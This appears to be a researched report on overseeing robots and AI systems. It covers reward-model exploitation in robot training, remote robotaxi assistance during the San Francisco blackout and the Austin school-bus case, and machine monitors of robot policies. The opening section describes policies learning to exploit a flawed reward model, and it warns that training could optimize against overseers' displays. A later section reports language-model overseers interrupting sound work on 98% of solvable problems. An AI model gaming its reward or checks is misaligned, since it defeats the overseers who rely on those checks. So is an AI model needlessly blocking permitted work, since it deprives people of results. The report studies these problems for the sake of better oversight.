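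The team also ran the trained policies on a real arm. The arm opened the wrong drawer in 8.3% of trials before this training, in 24.2% after training with Robometer, and in 10.0% after training on the simulator's record.

Robometer had seemed trustworthy because it gave successes much higher scores than most failures. But most failures were attempts in which the arm achieved little. Opening the wrong drawer scored 0.61 on average, nearly as much as opening the right one (0.64), while the average for all attempts was 0.32. For gentle training, Luo and colleagues use the rule

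rate of change of ln p(c) = E[r | c] − E[r]

where p(c) is how often outcome c occurs, E[r | c] is its average score and E[r] is the average over all attempts. An outcome becomes more common if it scores above average, even if another outcome scores higher. Both kinds of drawer opening were above average, so both increased. The rule may also explain the 2017 illusion, since a hand in front of the object would look better than one nowhere near it.

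These experiments used ordinary camera frames, and none involved training a policy against a display designed for overseers. The same problem seems likely with such a display. For example, training that rewarded the consistency score of Seligmann and colleagues could produce an arm that heads for the wrong box without ever changing its plan. A display can affect training even when it isn't part of the reward. If evaluators approve runs in which a wristband stays still, and the policy learns from their approval, training will favour whatever keeps the wristband still.

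A developer could keep one sensor out of training and use it only for checks. Training then doesn't optimize directly for that sensor's readings, but if the developer repeatedly keeps only the policies that pass the check, the readings gradually become an optimization target too.

Luo and colleagues offer a test to run before training. The developer records the untrained policy's attempts, has a person or a simulator label the outcomes, and compares the average score of each bad outcome with that of the attempts it could replace. If the bad outcome scores higher, training will probably make it more common. The test predicted the result in all nine of their studies, and the team made seven of those predictions before training. It needed 120 to 512 labelled attempts, compared with 5,040 attempts in a single training run.

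They also found a fix for the drawer task. After each simulated attempt, the software moved every object not named in the instruction back to its starting position, rendered the frames again and had Robometer score the new frames. Opening the wrong drawer then earned little reward, and training raised success by 14.1 points with almost no increase in wrong-drawer failures. The fix requires a simulator that can move the objects back, and the test finds only the bad outcomes that someone has thought to label.

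## How well does one person oversee many machines from afar?

Someone has to oversee a deployed robot while it works, and companies want that person to cover many machines. Plus One's crew chiefs each cover 20 or more robot arms, and Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has about 43 cars for every remote assistant on duty. Robotaxis provide the best field evidence on this kind of oversight, because federal investigators, a US senator and the city of San Francisco have all examined how Waymo's assistants performed. The assistants are overseers because they advise the car but don't steer it.

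### Long watches and cold starts

People who watch for a rare event get worse at spotting it over time. In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer tick round a dial for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed more jumps after the first half hour, a decline psychologists call the vigilance decrement. A reliable robot creates the same conditions. If an arm makes 500 picks an hour and fails once in 200, the person watching it has one failure to catch about every 24 minutes.

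The other limit concerns situation awareness, which *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) defines as perceiving and understanding the relevant state of the surroundings. Drivers maintain it by driving, while someone who only receives information about the drive has less of it and is less prepared to step in. The paper also reviews research on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong, and on "approval fatigue", in which people who approve one request after another stop paying attention to them. It presents an argument about software agents based on earlier research and reports no new experiment.

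A company can avoid long periods of monitoring by having people respond only when a machine sends a request for help, as Plus One does. But the person who responds hasn't been following the scene, and has a few seconds to work out where the machine is, what it has been doing and what is moving around it.

Companies try to limit fatigue with breaks. Senator Edward Markey's office has published a file of letters from seven American companies about their remote staff, beginning with Interiano's *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (2026). Aurora's specialists, who support driverless trucks, work 12-hour shifts and must leave their desks during breaks. May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles, requires a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes of work. Waymo lets assistants log out whenever they are tired. The companies gave the senator no figures on whether errors become more common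 late in a shift.

### Fan-out

The number of machines one person can handle is called fan-out. The usual formula is

fan-out = NT / IT + 1

where NT, the neglect time, is how long a machine can work acceptably without attention, and IT, the interaction time, is how long the person spends on it each time. While one machine works alone, the person has time for NT/IT others, and the "+ 1" is the first machine.

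A Plus One crew chief who takes six seconds per answer can cover 20 arms only if each arm works for at least 19 × 6 = 114 seconds between requests. If the crew chief needs another four seconds to make sense of each unfamiliar scene, each answer takes 10 seconds, and the number of arms one person can cover falls to 114/10 + 1, or about 12. A display that makes the scene quicker to understand could therefore let each person cover several more arms.

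The formula gives an upper limit, because it assumes requests never overlap. Neglect time is also easy to overestimate. It ends when the machine's work stops being acceptable, which may be well before the machine requests help, if it ever does.

### Seventy assistants and 3,000 cars

In its letter to Markey, Waymo said it has about 70 assistants on duty worldwide at any time, for a fleet of over 3,000 cars. Waymo's public *Advice, not control* (2026) gives the same figures. That is about 43 cars per assistant. If every car were running, each assistant would have about 84 seconds per car per hour.

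Because not every car runs all the time, staff time per ride is also a useful measure. Seventy people on duty around the clock work a total of 11,760 hours a week, and Waymo reports 400,000 rides and four million miles a week. That is at most 106 seconds of an assistant's time per ride, or one assistant-hour per 340 miles. The actual time is lower because the 70 include a team that deals with collisions, police and towing.

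No assistant has a fixed set of cars. A car's request goes to someone who is free and certified for that type of question, and the exchange usually lasts seconds. Waymo also says the car resolves the vast majority of its requests by itself before anyone answers. At a hypothetical 20 seconds of an assistant's time per request, one assistant could cover 43 cars only if each car went at least 14 minutes (42 × 20 = 840 seconds) between requests that need an answer.

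According to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, seven autonomous vehicle companies all refused to disclose how often their remote staff intervene. Waymo called the raw number "not material" to its driving system's performance, partly because so many requests for help resolve themselves.

### When every car asks at once

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco and turned off traffic lights across the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote assistant to confirm that they should proceed. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But they sent so many requests at once that a backlog formed, and cars waiting for replies added to the congestion.

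During San Francisco's December power outage, Waymo's robotaxis stopped for at least two minutes nearly 1,600 times, according to city officials cited in *SF leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during Dec. power outage* (Wang, 2026). The SFCTA, San Francisco's county transport authority, describes over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that is probably a count of stoppages, since *Waymo's robotaxis froze when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark* (Jacobs) puts the company's Bay Area fleet at just over 800. In at least 63 cases, people had to retrieve a car manually. Stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires.

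San Francisco officials had trouble reaching Waymo during the power outages. The Voice of San Francisco reports that city staff made 31 calls to the company's hotline for first responders, and that one staff member spent 53 minutes on hold. At 5:46 p.m., the mayor texted Waymo's chief executive about a car blocking a fire truck. The company paused its service at 6 p.m., according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026).

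Fan-out shows how staffing that is comfortable on a normal day can fail this badly. Suppose each of 800 cars drives for two minutes between dark signals and asks for confirmation at each one, and each answer takes 20 seconds. Fan-out is then 120/20 + 1 = 7, so 70 assistants can cover only 490 cars, even if they ignore every other city. With 800 cars, each one gets an answer only every 800 × 20/70 ≈ 229 seconds. It spends 120 of those seconds driving, 20 getting its answer, and the remaining 89 waiting in the queue while it blocks the junction.

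Waymo told Markey that it plans staffing from records of requests for help by city and time of day, and from projected trips and mileage. That works when cars run into trouble independently, but a blackout triggers hundreds of requests at once.

Waymo's main technical fix is to give its cars information about power outages so that they cross junctions more decisively when the traffic lights are out. This lengthens neglect time without adding staff, but fewer requests for help also mean fewer chances for people to catch a car's mistakes. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, told the senator that it monitors how busy its staff are and can reduce the number of cars available. Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) reports that Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wants federal rules that guarantee backup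 staff.

Others think people were the bottleneck. In CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall*, engineering professor Billy Riggs argues that the cars could have pulled over without a mobile connection, and that less human interference would make them safer. CBS News also reports that cars lost contact with their base when the mobile network failed, a detail missing from Waymo's account. If they did, extra assistants could not have helped those cars.

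Some of the stalled robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis. Stanford CIS, a research centre on internet law, points out that clearing such a jam may require freeing particular cars first, which is difficult if the company treats each car as independent. An assistant who sees only one car's camera feeds and request for help can't tell which car is blocking the rest without a display that shows the whole group on a map.

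### Advice and remote driving

Waymo's assistants can answer a question or suggest a path, and the car's software decides whether to follow it. Waymo also has a tool for getting a stopped car off a fast road. The tool moves the car a short distance at 2 mph with fixed steering angles, and Waymo says nobody has used it outside training.

Tesla gives its staff more control. They can change a car's path, nudge it forwards or backwards, and, as a last resort, drive it, which makes them operators rather than overseers. They can take over only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and the software then limits them to 10 mph.

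This makes delay more important. According to Markey's office, research suggests that remote driving can become dangerous at a delay of 300 milliseconds. A car going 10 mph travels about 1.3 metres in that time. Tesla did not give the senator a figure for its own delay. Waymo's median one-way delay is about 150 milliseconds from its American centres and 250 milliseconds from those in the Philippines. When a remote worker is giving advice, this delay matters less than the seconds the worker takes to read the scene and reply.

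Remote driving could have cleared some of the junctions in San Francisco without sending anyone out, provided the connection worked. But it takes a person's full attention for as long as the car is moving, so each person can oversee fewer cars just when many need help. Giving the car advice is quicker, and the companies argue that it is also safer because the car will reject a dangerous suggestion, though a case in Texas casts doubt on that.

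### The school bus in Austin

*Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes an incident in Austin at about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026. In daylight and clear weather, a school bus had stopped to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. A Waymo car with nobody in it approached from the opposite direction and was the first vehicle to stop.

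Three other vehicles then passed the bus on its own side of the road. The Waymo sent a prompt to remote assistance: "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth vehicle passed. An assistant in Novi, Michigan, replied "No", and the Waymo drove past the bus while its stop arms were still extended. The vehicle behind followed it, and nobody crashed.

The report establishes that the signals were on and that the car stopped, then moved off after receiving the assistant's wrong answer. The NTSB has not determined a probable cause, and it doesn't describe what the assistant saw, how recent the images were or how long the assistant took to reply. It also doesn't say whether the car would have stayed stopped without the answer, which matters because Waymo's cars often resolve their questions without help.

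Some accounts of the case go further than the evidence. The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026) reports that the passing traffic prompted the car's query, but the NTSB gives only the order of events. Markey's office asks whether the assistant held an American driving licence and whether a slow connection had delivered outdated images. Both explanations are less likely because the assistant was in Michigan, and the staff with foreign licences and the longer delays are in the Philippines. A bad connection that morning is still possible.

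Different explanations would call for different remedies:

| Possible explanation | What would help |
|---|---|
| The images didn't show the lights or the stop arms clearly | Another camera view, or a close-up |
| The images were out of date | Live video with its age displayed |
| The assistant saw the signals but misjudged them or pressed the wrong button | Training, or a second confirmation |
| The assistant misread the question | Separate questions about the bus and its signals |

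The last possibility arises because the prompt combined two questions. The assistant's "No" could mean that the vehicle wasn't a school bus or that its signals were off, and the car could not distinguish the two meanings.

Changing Lanes, a transport newsletter, reports that Waymo's assistants usually view camera feeds and sensor data, but it doesn't describe the images in this case. Other companies describe richer displays. Zoox says its staff can see what the car's system detects and plans to do next, and Motional says its cars send a proposed plan for approval. If the Waymo car's software was detecting stop arms, an assistant with a display like Zoox's might have noticed.

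The case also exposes a weakness in the claim that cars reject bad advice. A car can reject a path that would hit a cyclist because its sensors detect the cyclist. But it requests help when its own information is inconclusive, so it may have little basis for rejecting a wrong answer. As a safeguard, the software could require a second person to confirm a "No" before the car moves, since a wrong "No" sends it past children who may be crossing, while a wrong "Yes" blocks a lane for a minute.

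This may not be the only mistake of its kind. Hawkins reports in *Waymo denies using remote drivers after Senate testimony goes viral* that Waymo blamed a remote assistant's incorrect prompt for one of its cars running a red light in 2024. But most of the reported school bus cases involve no known human error. Waymo attributed earlier ones to software that made cars slow or stop for a bus and then proceed, and in December 2025 it recalled 3,067 vehicles for an update.

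The NTSB has since added a case from 25 March 2026 to its investigation, according to Talk1370, an Austin radio station. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months, so it may not appear before 2027.

### Feeling sure and finding the fault

Nobody has published how confident the Austin assistant was, but a software experiment suggests that confidence would have been a poor guide. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people write short Python programs with an AI coding agent. The participants were users checking work done for them, and the experiment did not involve a robot.

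Each person did six tasks. The agent's code was correct in two, failed the supplied checks because of an obvious defect in another two, and passed them despite a hidden defect in the remaining two. One program with a hidden defect was supposed to subtract refunds from a customer's bill but ignored them. Running the supplied example wouldn't reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. The researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

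Participants fixed 28 of the 71 hidden defects for which there was a usable result. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 cases where they didn't fix the defect. Average confidence was 4.30 for fixed defects and 4.12 for unfixed ones in the first round, and 4.22 and 3.94 in the second. The share of defects they fixed ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another. Seeing their results after the first round didn't significantly change their confidence, although they did better in the second.

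Most people had made some effort. Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far each check got:

| Stage reached | Cases, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did something beyond the required checks | 65 |
| Checked a risk relevant to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

The other two fixes came from people who read and edited the code directly. The largest drop-off was between taking any action and taking a relevant one. In five cases, people misread the evidence in front of them.

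People seemed to be more careful after an obvious failure, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after an obvious one, and 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from six people, and the researchers treat the pattern as suggestive. If it also holds for people overseeing robots, the crew chief would be more cautious after a robot dropped an item, but would soon lose that extra caution over a long run of good picks.

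People overseeing machines might do better than the participants, because it's easier to judge whether a bus has its stop arms out than whether a program handles refunds. But they might also do worse, because a robotaxi assistant replies in seconds and usually can't test anything. The participants could run tests, and they spent 10.8 minutes on average on tasks where they dealt with the hidden defect, compared with 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't.

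### How to measure oversight

Dissanayake and colleagues distinguish between perceived oversight (how careful people think they were), behavioural oversight (what they did to check) and effective oversight (whether they dealt with the fault). Only the last shows whether the machine is safer, though the others can help explain a failure. For instance, participants rated their own thoroughness higher on average when they fixed the hidden defect (4.14 out of 5) than when they missed it (3.49). Their eye movements and heart data did not reliably indicate success.

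Measuring how effective oversight is requires knowing where the faults were. For a robotaxi service, this means auditing a random sample of driving, including trips when the car never asked for help. The company can then calculate the hit rate and the false alarm rate. The audits that companies described to Markey mostly start from remote sessions. Tesla, for example, reviews a random selection of help requests, so its review misses cars that should have asked for help but didn't.

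A company can also slip recorded scenes with known answers into an assistant's queue, as airport security systems do when they insert images of weapons into X-ray scans. Waymo already uses recordings of real events in training. In live work, the inserted faults would have to be rare, because people who expect a fault in every third scene will look harder than usual.

An overseer's accuracy alone may not show whether they do any good. Suppose cars send a remote assistant 1,000 questions, and the cars' own best guesses are right in 980 of them. The assistant corrects 18 of the 20 wrong guesses but overturns 20 of the 980 right ones. The assistant has then answered 978 questions correctly, but the cars alone would have answered 980 correctly. Errors also need to be weighted by severity, since wrongly passing a school bus is much worse than needlessly waiting behind a parked one. An evaluation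 should therefore compare the harm with the assistant's answers to the harm without them.

That comparison is hard to make with real traffic. In a filing to California's regulator about the blackout, Waymo said it can't always tell whether a stopped car needed the help it received. The company could estimate this by replaying the car's recordings in simulation without that help.

Waymo measures its assistants by correctness and handling time. Handling time matters when cars are queuing, but rewarding speed could discourage assistants from taking the extra look that would find a fault. Waymo told the senator that answers take "a matter of seconds" on average, but a yearly average can stay low despite long waits on a night like 20 December. A company should also report how long cars wait at the busiest times.

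### What the rules require

Under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, developers must design high-risk AI systems, including their interfaces, so that people can oversee them effectively. In Mitchell and colleagues' summary, overseers must be able to monitor the system for anomalies, stay alert to automation bias, interpret its outputs, and disregard, override or reverse them. The article also requires a way to stop the system safely. A display that leaves out the leaking suction cup could fail the monitoring requirement, and a ten-second delay could make the stop button useless.

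These duties do not apply yet. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The earlier date is for sensitive uses the Act lists, such as hiring, and the later one is for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. Cars come under separate vehicle-approval rules, so Article 14 wouldn't directly bind a robotaxi service in Europe.

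Article 14 sets no limit on how many machines one person may oversee, no maximum response time and no minimum hit rate. Mitchell and colleagues criticise such frameworks for including little on whether overseers can realistically do what the rules require at each decision.

The United States has no federal standards for remote assistance, as Markey's office points out. Zoox cites a California regulation on training remote staff, and after the blackout the state's motor vehicle department told reporters it was drafting standards for remote drivers. Another California law covers how driverless cars and their operators must respond to emergency crews. Texas law required the car in Austin to stay stopped while the bus's signals were on, regardless of the remote assistant's answer, but the NTSB mentions no rule about what the assistant should have been able to see.

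## What changes when the overseer is a machine?

A crew chief who oversees 20 robot arms can look at only a few of their picks, but a program could check every one. Developers usually choose a vision-language model for this job, and some train smaller programs. In most of the experiments below, the overseer was a program. Two comparisons tested people against machines at answering questions about scenes or watching someone else's reasoning, and people served as operators in a test of AI advice.

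### What each can take in

Wristbands, tones and drawn paths help people because nobody can follow thousands of numbers a second. A machine overseer can, so it doesn't need sensory substitution. It could read the leaking suction cup's vacuum pressure from the robot's log and calculate when the carton will fall. It can also read joint angles, motor commands and the policy's internal activity. This removes the problem of unshown state, but the crack in the bottle stays hidden because no sensor records it. The overseer also can't interpret a network's activity just by having access to it. The failure detectors that use this activity first had to learn from recorded runs.

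A vision-language model accepts only images and text, so developers have to write out the robot's measurements for it. *Spotter* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that images of the current moment were not enough to tell a recovery from a repeated mistake. The team stopped a simulated arm just after it had missed a grasp, and let it try again eight times from the same point. They gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra only the images from around that point, and it ranked a successful attempt above a failed one 53% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The team argues that the task also requires the history of the attempt and the robot's measurements. *MotorMind* (2026) also recommends combining a model's judgements of progress with measured feedback from the robot.

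### Speed, cost and fatigue

Plus One's crew chiefs take about six seconds to answer a request. A small learned program in *RoboMonitor* (2026) takes about 0.2 seconds per check. *RoboJev* (Chen, 2026) reports that a vision-language model can judge a whole attempt from ten frames in 0.26 seconds, at a computing cost of about $0.19 per 1,000 verdicts, excluding video processing and serving. At that speed, one high-end processor could judge the 10,000 picks that 20 arms make in an hour in about 43 minutes, for less than $2 in computing costs. Large models that reason before answering are slower and more expensive.

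Unlike a person, a program doesn't lose concentration over a long shift, but its blind spots don't change either. Two crew chiefs may miss different faults, while 20 copies of one model will tend to miss the same ones. Long episodes are also a problem for language models because they can read only a limited amount of text at once. The software in *Spotter* condenses older measurements and, when the conversation gets too long, restarts it from a written recap.

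### Judging success from pictures

Chen's model had a balanced accuracy of 95.2% on 268 attempts that it had not trained on. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of successes judged correctly and the share of failures judged correctly, so guessing gives 50%. All the attempts came from one model of robot arm.

Scores are lower when the robots and tasks vary. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,197 attempts from 14 public sources. The best, Gemini 3 Flash, averaged 77%. Models did well when they could tell the outcome from which object had moved, but little better than chance when it depended on contact, such as whether a peg was fully in its socket. None exceeded 60% on assembly tasks of that kind. The five models trained to detect robot failures did worse than every general-purpose model except the smallest.

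In its reasoning, one model, Gemma-4-31B, tended to assume success when the evidence was ambiguous. For an overseer, this is more dangerous than wrongly reporting a failure, because it lets real failures through. More reasoning didn't correct the bias. Cropping each picture to the area that showed the outcome raised Gemini's average from 77.3% to 79.7%. It corrected 223 verdicts but made 160 correct ones wrong.

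These figures may understate what a developer could achieve now, since the test left out the strongest models of late 2026. The tested models also received only pictures and the instruction, although four of the sources had recorded force or sound, which could help with questions about contact.

Other 2026 results are similar. In *OSCAR* (2026), GPT-5's labels matched the human labels on 78 of 100 clips of real robots. *RoboTrustBench* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4's judgments of task completion and safety risk matched people's relatively well, but that models can't yet replace people where fine visual detail matters. Human judgment is also an imperfect standard. *SafeStage* (2026) found close agreement between automatic safety checks and human reviewers on 240 simulated runs, but warns that people watching a video can miss brief contacts and small clearances.

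Asking a second model helps less than one might expect. When at least one of the two best models in *FailBench* misjudged an attempt, both did 27% of the time. Given their error rates, both were wrong on roughly 11% of all attempts, compared with about 6% if their errors had been independent. In the same test, a majority vote of the three best models scored 78%, compared with 76% for the best model alone, and cost about three times as much.

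Navasardyan and colleagues measured the overlap between judges, but for oversight, the overlap between a judge and the policy it monitors matters more. Some overlap seems likely because the policy, like the judge, may have started out as a vision-language model, and the two often use the same cameras. If the gripper hides a carton from the camera, both may make the same error about it.

### The same views for people and machines

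Few experiments give people and machines the same signals. *ESI-Bench* (Hong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) did so with questions about simulated rooms, such as whether two objects were touching. In one condition, people and models had a single fixed view. In another, they could move around and handle objects for up to 30 steps before answering. In a third, they received a sequence of views chosen to settle the question.

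| Accuracy | Fixed view | Own choice of views | Best views supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical contact: GPT-5 | 40.0% | 64.2% | 90.0% |
| Physical contact: people | 35.8% | 88.3% | 90.8% |
| Partly hidden objects: GPT-5 | 32.6% | 47.4% | 86.3% |
| Partly hidden objects: people | 37.9% | 80.0% | 87.4% |
| Geometric arrangement: GPT-5 | 25.3% | 26.0% | 26.0% |
| Geometric arrangement: people | 32.4% | 74.3% | 86.3% |

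On the first two kinds of question, GPT-5 did about as well as people when both had the same views. When both had to choose where to look, people did much better. They sought out views that could prove them wrong, whereas the models settled on an answer early, with high confidence. So a designer who replaces a crew chief with a model should probably fix the camera angles in advance rather than rely on the model to choose them. Even from the best views, though, GPT-5 couldn't judge geometric arrangements, such as whether three objects formed an equilateral triangle. It also did much worse than people on questions about mirrors.

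The models in this test, GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1, are no longer the newest. *Spatial-Interactor* (2026) describes a related gap across several benchmarks, with models recognising spatial relations in single views better than they track them as a scene changes.

An overseer also has to decide whether to intervene. *AI Assistants Overassist* (Teo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) compared how people and language models make this decision on text puzzles. Both saw a weaker model's written reasoning, 50 characters at a time, and could interrupt once with advice. On 30 brain teasers, the models intervened earlier and more often than people did.

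The models also interrupted early on a larger set of 1,500 problems, including mathematics and computer code, stepping in after seeing 18% of the reasoning on average. GPT-5.2 interrupted on 98% of the problems that the weaker model would have solved alone. When the models could see the full reasoning and whether the answer was right, they intervened in fewer than 3% of such cases, so they could recognise a sound solution once it was finished. Telling them to intervene only if truly necessary made little difference. Warehouse robots stopped this readily would get little done, but the setting here was tutoring, and a model watching a robot might behave differently.

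Neither comparison involved a person overseeing a working robot, and studies that replace the human overseer with a program don't fill that gap. In *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025), an agent decides at each step whether to act or ask, while an overseer decides whether to trust it or check. The overseer can change the action only if the agent has asked. The paper proves that, under certain assumptions about costs and rewards, the overseer is no worse off when the agent gains from acting more independently. In a grid world with lava, the agent learned to ask and the overseer learned to check near the lava, and the agent never entered it.

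The "human" in that grid world was a learned policy that made corrections by choosing at random among moves that avoided lava. In the main experiment, which used software tasks, the "human" was a language model with 30 billion parameters. Neither has a person's reaction time or limits on attention, so the results can't show whether a crew chief would learn to check at the right moments.

### Spotter: checking while the robot keeps moving

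If a robot has to wait for a large model's approval before every movement, it spends much of its time standing still. Li and colleagues instead let the policy work while two models check it from behind:

1. The policy carries out a short run of movements and goes straight on to the next.
2. A small model, the screener, receives the camera views and measurements from the finished run and gives it a risk score. Its threshold is low because the team consider a missed error far more costly than a false alarm.
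3. After two flags in a row, a larger model called the judge reviews the episode so far. Signs that the gripper has closed on nothing can bring in the judge sooner. The arm keeps moving in the meantime.
4. If the judge confirms an error, the arm stops. The judge writes a short repair plan made of basic movements, such as opening the gripper or returning to an earlier pose, and predicts what the robot should observe afterwards.
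5. The arm carries out the plan and the policy takes over again. At the next check, the judge must say whether its prediction came true. If it didn't, the next repair has to be of a different kind.

The policy can't get too far ahead of the checks. If j is the last run checked, the policy may start run i only if

i − j ≤ K

where K is a fixed limit. Otherwise the arm waits.

In one example, the arm had to move a lime from a pan to a plate. The gripper missed the lime, but the arm headed for the plate anyway and had left the pan by the time the judge confirmed the mistake. To correct it, the arm returned to its earlier pose and moved the gripper to the right, because the first attempt had been too far left.

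The team tested two policies, Cosmos Policy and π0.5, on 24 simulated kitchen tasks, with 1,200 attempts per policy. They compared Spotter with Harness VLA. In Harness VLA, a vision-language model plans every step and uses the policy as a tool, so the arm waits for each decision.

| Success rate | Cosmos Policy | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Policy alone, with extra time | 67.9% | 64.3% |
| Model decides every step (Qwen) | 65.2% | 60.5% |
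| Spotter (Qwen) | 71.7% | 68.4% |
| Spotter (GPT-6 Astra, with one worked example) | 73.5% | 71.8% |

Qwen is an open model, weaker than the planners that Harness VLA's developers used, so the second row may not show that design at its best. A smaller test on two-armed tasks included both models:

| 150 simulated attempts with π0.5 | Success rate | Time per successful attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 48% | 42 s |
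| Model decides every step (GPT-6 Astra) | 56% | 155 s |
| Spotter (GPT-6 Astra) | 56% | 72 s |
| Spotter (Qwen) | 53% | 56 s |

With the stronger model, both designs succeeded equally often, but Spotter took less than half the time. On a real arm, Spotter raised successes from 16 to 25 out of 30. But with Qwen, failed attempts in the kitchen tasks took four to five times as long as without Spotter.

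The main difficulty was correcting errors, not detecting them. With a perfect failure detector and an arm that simply backed up and retried after each failure, the policies succeeded no more often than they did alone with extra time. When Qwen was the judge and intervened, the policy would have failed on its own in about 85% of cases. But a single repair rescued only 10% to 20% of the failing attempts, depending on the policy and the judge. This supports the earlier point that a good warning has little value without a good intervention.

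The delay in Spotter's checks does little harm after a missed grasp, because the arm can go back and try again. To prevent an irreversible mistake, such as dropping a glass bottle, Spotter would have to check before the arm moves.

### Good runs that the overseer spoils

A machine overseer can also ruin attempts that would have succeeded. *Body and Soul* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured this by running the same 200 simulated scenes with and without supervision by GPT-6 Astra. The policy, Xiaomi-Robotics-1, succeeded in 115 scenes on its own. With supervision, it failed in 11 of those scenes but succeeded in 37 others, for a total of 141.

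If b is the policy's success rate alone, r the share of its successes that survive supervision and s the share of its failures that supervision rescues, the new success rate is

S = br + (1 − b)s

Here that gives 0.575 × 0.904 + 0.425 × 0.435 = 70.5%. If the same overseer, with the same r and s, watched an arm that already succeeds 96% of the time, like the one in the Mercedes-Benz pilot, the success rate would fall to about 89%, because there would be far more successes to lose than failures to rescue. To avoid lowering the success rate, the overseer would have to preserve at least 98.2% of the successes.

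A reliable robot would probably give the overseer fewer reasons to step in. In 92 of the 104 preserved successes, the overseer only watched. It took control of the arm in nine of the 11 lost scenes, but it also did so in 15 of the 37 rescues. With four weaker policies, supervision preserved 58 of 59 successes. Replacing GPT-6.1 Sol with GPT-6 Astra, a stronger overseer, raised the rescue rate from 27% to 44% but barely changed the share of successes preserved.

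All this takes a lot of computing. GPT-6 Astra received 71 requests per attempt on average with Xiaomi's policy, and 162 with π0.5.

### Signals written for machines

A vision-language model that checks camera images is doing a job designed for people, but developers can also design a signal for a program to read. Cui, Killian and Ammanabrolu (2026), in *Behavior Cue Reasoning*, tried this with language models that reason in text before acting. They cut the reasoning off at each step and forced the model to answer. Whenever the answer changed, they inserted the new one into the text after a special marker. After training on these texts, the model marked every new answer it was considering.

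One test compared two kinds of monitor in Hazardworld, a grid in which an agent has to reach a series of objects without breaking a rule such as "avoid water". The agent fails if it breaks the rule too many times.

The first was a language model that they trained to decide whether a stretch of reasoning would lead to a safe or an unsafe action, without reasoning about it first. They measured it by F1, which combines the share of real cases caught (recall) with the share of warnings that are correct (precision):

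F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

By the end of training, this monitor scored 60% with the markers and 48% without. The difference is unreliable because the score with markers fluctuated between 12% and 66% during training.

The other monitor was a simple program that checked the action written after each marker against rules based on what had happened in earlier runs. Its F1 score was 99.54%. When the agent chose an unsafe action, the program could substitute the last safe action the agent had considered, which existed in over 80% of such cases. The share of runs that succeeded rose from 46% to 96%, but the average reward per run, before any penalty for failure, fell from 4.64 to 3.99.

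Where a designer can define the danger exactly, it seems better to put the relevant fact in a fixed format and check it with a rule than to have a language model interpret free text. The comparison doesn't show that simple rules make better overseers in general, because these rules covered a small world with few possible moves and contained knowledge about danger that the model had to work out.

A good signal for a machine can therefore be a poor one for a person. The label "target: item 14" slows a crew chief down, but a program can compare it with the order immediately. That comparison would catch the arm heading for the wrong box if the arm moves towards the target it reports, which robots don't always do. The program in Hazardworld avoided this problem because it could check and replace the final action before the agent carried it out.

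### Advice that people don't trust

A machine can advise a person instead of intervening, but its advice has to be convincing as well as correct. *Combating Spatial Disorientation in a Dynamic Self-Stabilization Task Using AI Assistants* (Mannan, Hansen and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 20 operators. Each used a joystick to balance a simulated pendulum, which appeared on a screen as a rotating pattern of dots. Half the dots jumped around at random, so people could sense the movement but not which way was up. When the pendulum was about to fall, an AI assistant displayed an arrow showing which way to push.

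Some assistants were trained with reinforcement learning, which rewarded them for staying balanced, and others were trained to imitate people. In the first session, the reinforcement-learning assistants were better at preventing crashes, but their advice often went against people's instincts. After trying an assistant in the second session, only one of the 12 people with a reinforcement-learning assistant reported high trust in it, compared with four of the eight with an assistant trained to imitate people.

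These groups are very small, with four people per assistant. People's trust in an assistant also didn't match how often they followed its advice. By the team's estimate, they did so about 44% of the time overall, but 53% of the time with one of the distrusted assistants and 32% with one of the imitators. The estimate counts any push in the suggested direction within 0.45 seconds, so it includes some coincidences.

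The team then retrained the assistants on cases where people had disagreed with them. 70% of the 20 participants preferred the retrained version, and the imitators often came to perform as well as the others or better. An overseer might react the same way to a machine that recommends stopping a robot arm for no visible reason. Unlike these operators, an overseer would usually have a few seconds to ask for the evidence.

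### A machine filters and a person decides

A program can stop a robot, but it can't be held responsible for the decision. The system in *Improving dependability in robotized bolting operations* (2025) waits for an operator's approval after every step, and the operator is mainly responsible for handling faults. A machine overseer could help a company meet the EU AI Act's requirement for human oversight, but probably couldn't satisfy it alone.

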